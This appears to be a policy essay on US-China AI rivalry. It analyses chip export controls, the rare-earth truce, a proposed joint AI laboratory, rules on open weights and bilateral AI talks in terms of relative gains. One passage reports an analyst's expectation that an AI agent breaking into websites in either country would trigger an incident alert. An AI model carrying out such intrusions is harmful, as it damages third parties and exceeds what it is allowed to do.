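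Both sides delivered in stages, which eased the commitment problem. Washington could stop paying if Russia sold more technology, and Russia could resume its sales if the money stopped. American leverage weakened as NASA came to depend on Russian spacecraft. In 2000 Congress restricted payments to Russia for the space station out of concern that Russian technology was reaching Iran, but it later granted NASA an exemption, which the Congressional Research Service discusses in *Extending NASA’s Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act*.

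### Rare earths and chips

The United States and China have linked minerals to AI chips mainly by threatening each other. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs by restricting exports of seven rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors and guided weapons. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) gives this sequence.

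Washington also halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China that April but let them resume three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the resumption was part of the agreement on magnets. China widened its rare-earth controls in October, then suspended the new controls and the 2024 ban after Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month.

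This linkage is closer to the coercive kind that Tollison and Willett described than to the mutually beneficial kind. The truce was valuable to the United States compared with a full Chinese ban, since China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). But the United States was only recovering access it had before December 2024.

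The truce came under strain in November 2026, when Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres a few days before another summit. China's commerce ministry said this broke the two leaders' understandings, but it still extended the suspension of the minerals ban from 27 November to 27 January. It had already extended the rare-earth suspension to 10 January, when the tariff truce also expires. Voice of America quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, as noting that China had not abolished its export controls and still prohibited sales to American military users.

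With such short extensions, each side can respond to a breach within weeks, so neither has to trust the other for long. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* (2026) points out that Beijing could have retaliated by letting the minerals suspension expire. Instead, a Chinese airline ordered 50 Boeing jets soon afterwards, partly fulfilling an earlier pledge. Such a payment adds a good deal to American welfare but little to American power, so a government that cared mostly about rank would not give up much for it.

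Minerals have helped China get some older chips, but neither government appears to have offered frontier weights in exchange for minerals. In such a trade, China would be offering a temporary benefit in return for a permanent transfer, because a mineral embargo becomes less effective as the other country opens mines and builds stockpiles, while copied weights can't be recalled.

### The government's share of chip sales

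The US government has also tried to profit directly from letting China buy chips. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. That December, Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25 percent share.

Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* explains how the second arrangement works. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law forbids charging for export licences. The administration therefore requires chips made in Taiwan to enter the United States for a security review before going to China, and collects a 25 percent tariff when they are imported. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who opposes the policy, cited closed-door testimony that Trump had originally demanded half of Nvidia's profits from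 these sales.

The arrangement has raised little money. In July 2026 a commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to Chinese customers for the quarter ending 25 October, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them (Financial Express, 2026, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). Even if the tariff applied to all of those sales, it would have raised $600 million, less than the federal government spends in an hour.

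Whatever the amount, this payment does little to even out the two countries' gains. If Nvidia pays the tariff out of its profits, money moves from its shareholders to the US Treasury, and the total American gain stays the same. In the example of 4 and 10, the government would take 1 of the 4 and China would still gain 10. The tariff becomes a payment from China only if Nvidia can charge Chinese customers more. It works more like a side payment within the United States, which gives the government a financial reason to approve the sales.

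The policy also suggests that the administration's r was below 1, since otherwise it would have had to believe that the sales helped the United States at least as much as China. Some supporters did believe something close to that, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers. Beijing apparently also thought that American chips could hold back Chinese chipmakers, because it limited H200 imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips.

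### A laboratory that both countries control

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes avoiding the problem of payment by developing AI jointly from the start. A leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge into a new laboratory, and both governments would put their AI investment into it. The laboratory would recruit the best researchers and assemble the world's largest supply of computing power. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would divide inference compute roughly equally.

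*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, an earlier article by Goldstein and Salib (2025), adds that the laboratory could have one American and one Chinese chief executive, and that the two countries could share control and tax revenue equally.

This design would give the two states equal capabilities, but they would gain equally only if they started out equal. Suppose the leader's own AI is worth 10 to it, the follower's is worth 6, and the joint model would be worth 15 to each. The leader would gain 5 and the follower 9, so the leader would refuse if its r were above about 0.56. If the laboratory also prevented a dangerous race, and that was worth another 5 to each, the leader would refuse only if its r were above about 0.71.

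Dividing inference compute equally could require the leader to give up even more. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in Epoch's dataset, and China about 15 percent. If neither country built more, the United States would have to transfer two fifths of its computing power to China to equalise these shares. It would give up less if most new chips went to China for some years, but China would still gain much more than the United States.

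An unequal division of compute could serve as a side payment. In the example, a payment of 2 would leave the leader with 17 and the follower with 13, which preserves the original margin of 4 and gives each a gain of 7. The follower would still have a much better model than before, but could run fewer copies of it at once. This seems more acceptable to a leader than strict equality, although China might refuse a treaty that openly gave it the smaller share.

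Goldstein and Salib's argument is also weakest when the gap is large. They compare AI development to a 10-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. They write that someone who starts level with an opponent should want to cancel the race, but someone with a 9.5-mile lead may reasonably run. An American government that believes it leads "by a lot" could accept this reasoning and still refuse to join.

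### Whether a state could hide a better model

Goldstein and Salib reject a simple promise to exchange models because either state could secretly build a better model and share an inferior one. They favour the joint laboratory because, if it has the best researchers and the most chips, nobody else should be able to overtake it. They also think the most capable systems will need conspicuous industrial facilities, which each side could monitor under rules modelled on New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty. Only the very best models would need close monitoring.

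This would probably work against a state that tried to train a frontier model secretly from the start. The project would need a huge data centre, and colleagues would notice if several famous researchers disappeared from the laboratory.

But a cheating state would not have to start from the beginning. It could copy the joint base model and train it further, using whatever it had learned in secret. DeepSeek reported spending about $294,000 on the extra training that turned its base model into R1, the model that alarmed Washington in 2025, compared with roughly $5.6 million on training the base model. Both figures leave out much of the research cost, but they suggest that a large improvement can require far less computing power than the original training run.

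The laboratory's own rules would give each state an excuse for such work. Each would have to train its national version, and each would have a large supply of chips for running it. Inspectors could count the chips, but it would be much harder to tell whether a data centre was serving customers or training a secret model. Under New START, inspectors counted missiles and warheads, whose purpose was obvious. (Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.)

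Concern about rank would also make cheating harder to deter. Suppose the laboratory is worth 5 to each state, and a secret improvement would add 4 to the cheater's payoff and take 4 from its partner's. If the partner discovers the cheating, the laboratory closes and both lose its benefits. A state with r = 0 is deterred if the chance of discovery is at least 44 percent. At r = 0.5 the required chance rises to 71 percent, because the cheater also values its partner's loss, and at r = 1 discovery would have to be certain.

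Private companies could overtake the laboratory even if both governments were honest. Merging OpenAI with DeepSeek would leave Google, Anthropic and Alibaba outside, each with a strong commercial reason to build something better. To keep the laboratory ahead, Washington and Beijing would have to restrain their own companies or bring them in. If one government failed to do so and the laboratory closed as a result, the follower would keep the joint model and everything its engineers had learned from the leader's engineers.

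## What governments have refused and allowed in AI since 2025

Washington and Beijing have no joint AI laboratory, but they have made many smaller decisions about AI since 2025. If concern about relative gains drives these decisions, the country in the lead should hold back whatever would narrow its lead, even at some cost to its own companies, and allow the rest. The country behind should call for openness, because it would gain more from most exchanges. Both should cooperate fairly willingly where neither hands over any capability, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on the docking ring of 1975.

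Chip exports provide the best evidence of what the leading state will let a rival have. A company that owns a frontier model has its own reasons to keep the weights to itself, so the government rarely has to stop it from sharing them. Chipmakers, however, want to sell to China, so Washington has had to decide which chips they may sell.

### Old chips and new ones

On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters, "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go." The News' *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* notes that officials have not said what counts as "older". In practice, the government has decided which Nvidia products can go to China roughly by their age and power.

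| Nvidia product | American position in November 2026 | What Chinese companies have obtained |
|---|---|---|
| RTX Pro 5500 graphics card | Weak enough to export | More than 3 million ordered |
| H200 | Licensed since January 2026, with conditions | About 10,000 each for several large companies |
| Blackwell | Refused | Unknown number through unofficial channels |

Nvidia's H200 is two generations behind the company's newest chips. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would deny licences for such chips and began to review each application, as BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains. One condition, published in the Federal Register, caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers for domestic use. A government concerned about its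 lead would want such a cap, because it limits China's gain to a fraction of the American one. Once American buyers move on to newer chips, the quota for the old one stops growing.

Trump described the bar on Blackwell chips in similar terms. He told Fox News from Shenzhen that "in two years or three years" he would let Nvidia sell them to China "because they'll have something else", according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill in Congress, would also bar the sales for at least 18 months.

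A Blackwell chip sold in 2029 would do as many calculations as one sold today. Relaxing the ban once American companies have something better therefore makes sense if the government wants to stay ahead of China, but little sense if it mainly fears that China could reach some dangerous level of capability, such as designing a new pathogen. This makes Trump's timetable some of the clearest evidence that Washington cares about its lead, though there are other possible explanations. Chinese companies may make equally good chips by 2029, which would make a ban useless, and some military dangers fade as defenders repair the weaknesses that an older model can find.

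### Why so few H200s arrived

The United States approved about ten Chinese buyers to purchase up to 75,000 H200 chips each, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Together they could have bought up to about 750,000. In November, about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, two people told Reuters in a report that CNA published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The report also cites a July account that Beijing might let in fewer than 200,000 altogether.

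Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October were $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of the company's data-centre revenue as given in Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026). This figure is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile. At around $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the sales or the count is too high. Either way, few chips were delivered, as much because of China's decisions as American ones. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused to accept the chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

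The American decision to sell China the H200 fits the theory of relative gains badly, because the chip is a key input to AI. Reuters describes it as useful for training models and better in some respects than anything China makes. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the sales in January by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", Financial Express reported.

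Trump's own defence was about China's gain. "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," he said on 20 November. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chips are worth 6 to China now but also slow the growth of its chip industry, a later loss of 5. China's net gain is 1. If the sale is worth 2 to the United States, Washington should agree to it at any weight on relative gains up to 1. If the sale does nothing to slow Chinese chipmakers, China gains the full 6, and Washington should refuse at any weight above one third. Two officials who care equally about the American lead can therefore disagree about selling the H200 if they expect Huawei to respond differently.

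Trump's argument would also justify selling Blackwells, and Nvidia pushed for permission to do so. The administration refused, so it either doubted the argument or thought China would immediately gain too much from the better chip.

A rule based on the power of each chip can also fail to limit total computing power. Reuters reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of the weaker RTX cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If each did even a fifth of an H200's work, together they would match the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Weaker chips are less suitable for training a large model because engineers have to connect more of them, but they can still run one for many users.

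### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. For years BIS advised that providing computing power this way was a service outside its export rules. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, describes how a rule BIS released in mid-November reversed this position.

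Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre offering more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any of about twenty other countries. The limit equals roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers remote access used to train models for these companies.

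The rule is in tension with the goal of running American models on American hardware worldwide. Renting chips to a Chinese company ought to be safer for the United States than selling them, because Washington can order the supplier to cut the company off. But the company keeps any model it trains on them after the rental ends. A government concerned about its lead would therefore want to limit renting for training in particular, and the rule's details fit that aim fairly well. The limit on linked data centres affects training more than everyday use, because training a large model takes many connected chips. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos, which do little to help China build a frontier model.

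It is uncertain how much the United States gives up by this. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule would cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said it would have no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, we can infer little from the rule about how much weight Washington gives to China's gain, because a leading state that loses almost nothing by refusing will refuse even if it cares only slightly about its lead.

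The official reasons don't make the motive clear either. BIS (2026) described the United States as the global leader in advanced computing and said it wanted to keep sensitive technology from threatening national security. After the May summit in Beijing, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said more directly that it would be "dumb" to sell leading technology to "a country that could reverse engineer it and leapfrog it", as quoted in Fudan University's article. Rubio, at least, was therefore thinking about which country would be ahead.

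### What China asks for and what it turns down

Xi has consistently argued for openness. At the Washington summit in September 2026, he said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other (Yadav, *Xi will take every data centre we don't want*). In his July speech in Shanghai, he urged countries to use open-source AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies (The Daily Jagran, 2026).

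A follower gives up nothing by making such appeals, so its response to a real offer is better evidence. When the United States offered the H200, China mostly declined. According to Fudan University's article, which gives a Chinese point of view, officials in Beijing worried that someone might tamper with the chips during the required testing in the United States. They also objected to Washington taking a share of the revenue and deciding who could buy. Chinese companies already supplied more than 41 percent of the AI chips shipped in their home market in 2025, and DeepSeek had adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips.

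Chinese technology companies evidently wanted the American chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Beijing was holding these companies back for the sake of its chip industry and its independence. China seems keen on things it can keep and use without permission, such as published weights, and wary of goods that would leave it relying on an American supplier, so the simple prediction that a follower favours openness needs correcting. This wariness fits Waltz's point about dependence better than his point about unequal gains.

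### Weights that the leader can download

Chinese companies have also given away many of their models. In late 2025, Perry World House described DeepSeek as fully committed to publishing its weights and said Alibaba and Baidu were moving towards publishing their best models, "no doubt with the encouragement of the Chinese state". Any American company can download these models. One might expect a state determined not to help its rival to stop this.

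The United States gains little capability from a Chinese model several months behind its own, but American businesses get cheaper AI and developers can study the methods. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) points out that Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a "wake-up call" in January 2025 but also said Americans would benefit from its efficiency. China may gain more. Researchers at Fudan University argue that when developers around the world build on Chinese models, Chinese software tools and cloud services spread too. Free Chinese models also make it harder for American companies to charge high prices. If publishing a model is worth 3 to China and 1 to the United States, the Chinese government should favour publishing it however much it cares about relative gains.

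Chinese companies also have their own reasons to publish model weights, such as attracting engineers and customers. A better test would come if one of them built the world's best model. If the government still let it publish the weights, concern about relative gains would look like a poor explanation of Chinese policy. If publication stopped, the earlier openness would look like a strategy for a country that was behind.

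American companies already follow something like the second pattern. Perry World House notes that they release less powerful models openly while keeping their best ones closed, and that even Meta has been stepping back from publishing its strongest. The American government has not forced them to do this. In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version was close to the best closed models of the time, and the government did not stop it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published ones. BIS never enforced the rule, and the November regulation rescinded it. Keeping frontier weights away from China therefore seems to depend mainly on companies' own decisions and security.

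The US government has objected more strongly when Chinese companies learn from closed models. A White House memorandum issued before the May summit accused foreign actors, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American systems. Those campaigns would narrow the American lead, but they would also take sales from American companies and break their terms of service.

### Talks from Beijing to Shenzhen

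The US and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed after Trump returned to office.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI between their governments. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was a protocol to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He also said the United States could hold the talks because it was in the lead. In September the two leaders added a channel for reporting AI incidents.

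Experts who spoke to VOA, the American broadcaster, did not expect the talks to include technological cooperation. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggested that one likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Before the channel could work, each government would need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and both would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

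On 10 November Bessent said that both sides also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Such an exchange would transfer a little knowledge, though far less than sharing a model or a training method would. When Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, mentioned no new AI agreement in its account of the meeting. That day Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December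 at the G20 summit in Miami.

This broadly matches the prediction that rivals will cooperate where they don't have to transfer anything valuable. But the theory doesn't explain the timing, because an incident channel would have transferred just as little in 2025, when there were no official talks. The change of president and later incidents involving AI agents probably mattered more.

An agreement can also affect rivals unequally even if neither hands anything over. Keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals would require limits on publishing weights. Chinese companies publish their best models and most American companies don't, so China would give up more under a strict protocol. Brundage and Werner argue that the two countries share an interest in human survival but have diverging interests in relative gains and the distribution of power. Rules on open weights could involve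 both the shared interest and the diverging ones.

### Other reasons to refuse

Commercial interest can fully explain why no American company has given China its best model. OpenAI or Anthropic would lose customers, so the government would have to pay or force them to share it. Commercial interest explains the Blackwell ban much less well, because Nvidia wanted to sell. But some companies benefit from chip controls. During the May summit, Anthropic published a report arguing that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in the controls to come within a few months of American models. Anthropic may well have been right, but it competes with those laboratories. The clearest test would be a Chinese offer that paid an American developer more than it stood to lose. If the developer wanted to accept and Washington stopped it, lost sales could not explain the refusal.

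Fear of terrorists and criminals is a sensible reason not to put a dangerous model in more hands, and Bessent gave it as the purpose of the talks, but it only partly explains the chip rules. Chinese buyers of the H200 must screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips, which may also keep out some criminals. But a Chinese company can't get a licence for Blackwells however well it guards its computers, and the November rule judges data-centre customers mainly by where they or their parent companies are headquartered. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies that report what they do there. A government mainly afraid of criminals would worry just as much about weights that American companies publish. It would also have good reason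 to help Chinese laboratories protect their models from theft, so an American offer of security advice would support this explanation.

Distrust of the Chinese government is harder to separate from concern about the lead. The November rule covers the countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Somalia. Nobody in Washington fears that Somalia will overtake the United States in AI, so hostility or instability explains the choice of countries better than rank does, although BIS may have used an existing list for convenience. American chip companies can sell Blackwells to Britain and Japan, which also suggests that trust matters, but neither country is close to building a frontier model. If a trusted ally caught up and Washington began to restrict chip sales to it, as it restricted Japan's access to F-16 data, distrust alone would not explain the policy. Inspections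 that could rule out military use would be another test, because they should satisfy Washington if it feared misuse, but not if it feared losing its lead.

Domestic politics appears to have shaped the November rule. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale took this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government, which recalls the dispute between the Pentagon and the Commerce Department over the FSX.

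Politicians can also use the rivalry to win other arguments. In September Trump said Xi would take "every data center that we don't want", while the administration was urging Americans to accept more of them. Such public remarks are poor evidence of how the government makes decisions. Internal records would be much better, especially if they showed that officials had rejected a sale because it would shorten the American lead, even though they considered the sale profitable and safe. Governments seldom publish such records during a dispute.

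No state appears to have formally offered to share a frontier model with another. Xi's BRICS proposal comes closest, but he addressed it to developing countries, and China's open models are not quite at the frontier. Trump said on 20 November that Washington was discussing "a very comprehensive deal with China" but gave no details. China doesn't seem to have formally asked for an American model either, and given its treatment of the H200, it might well refuse one offered with similar conditions.
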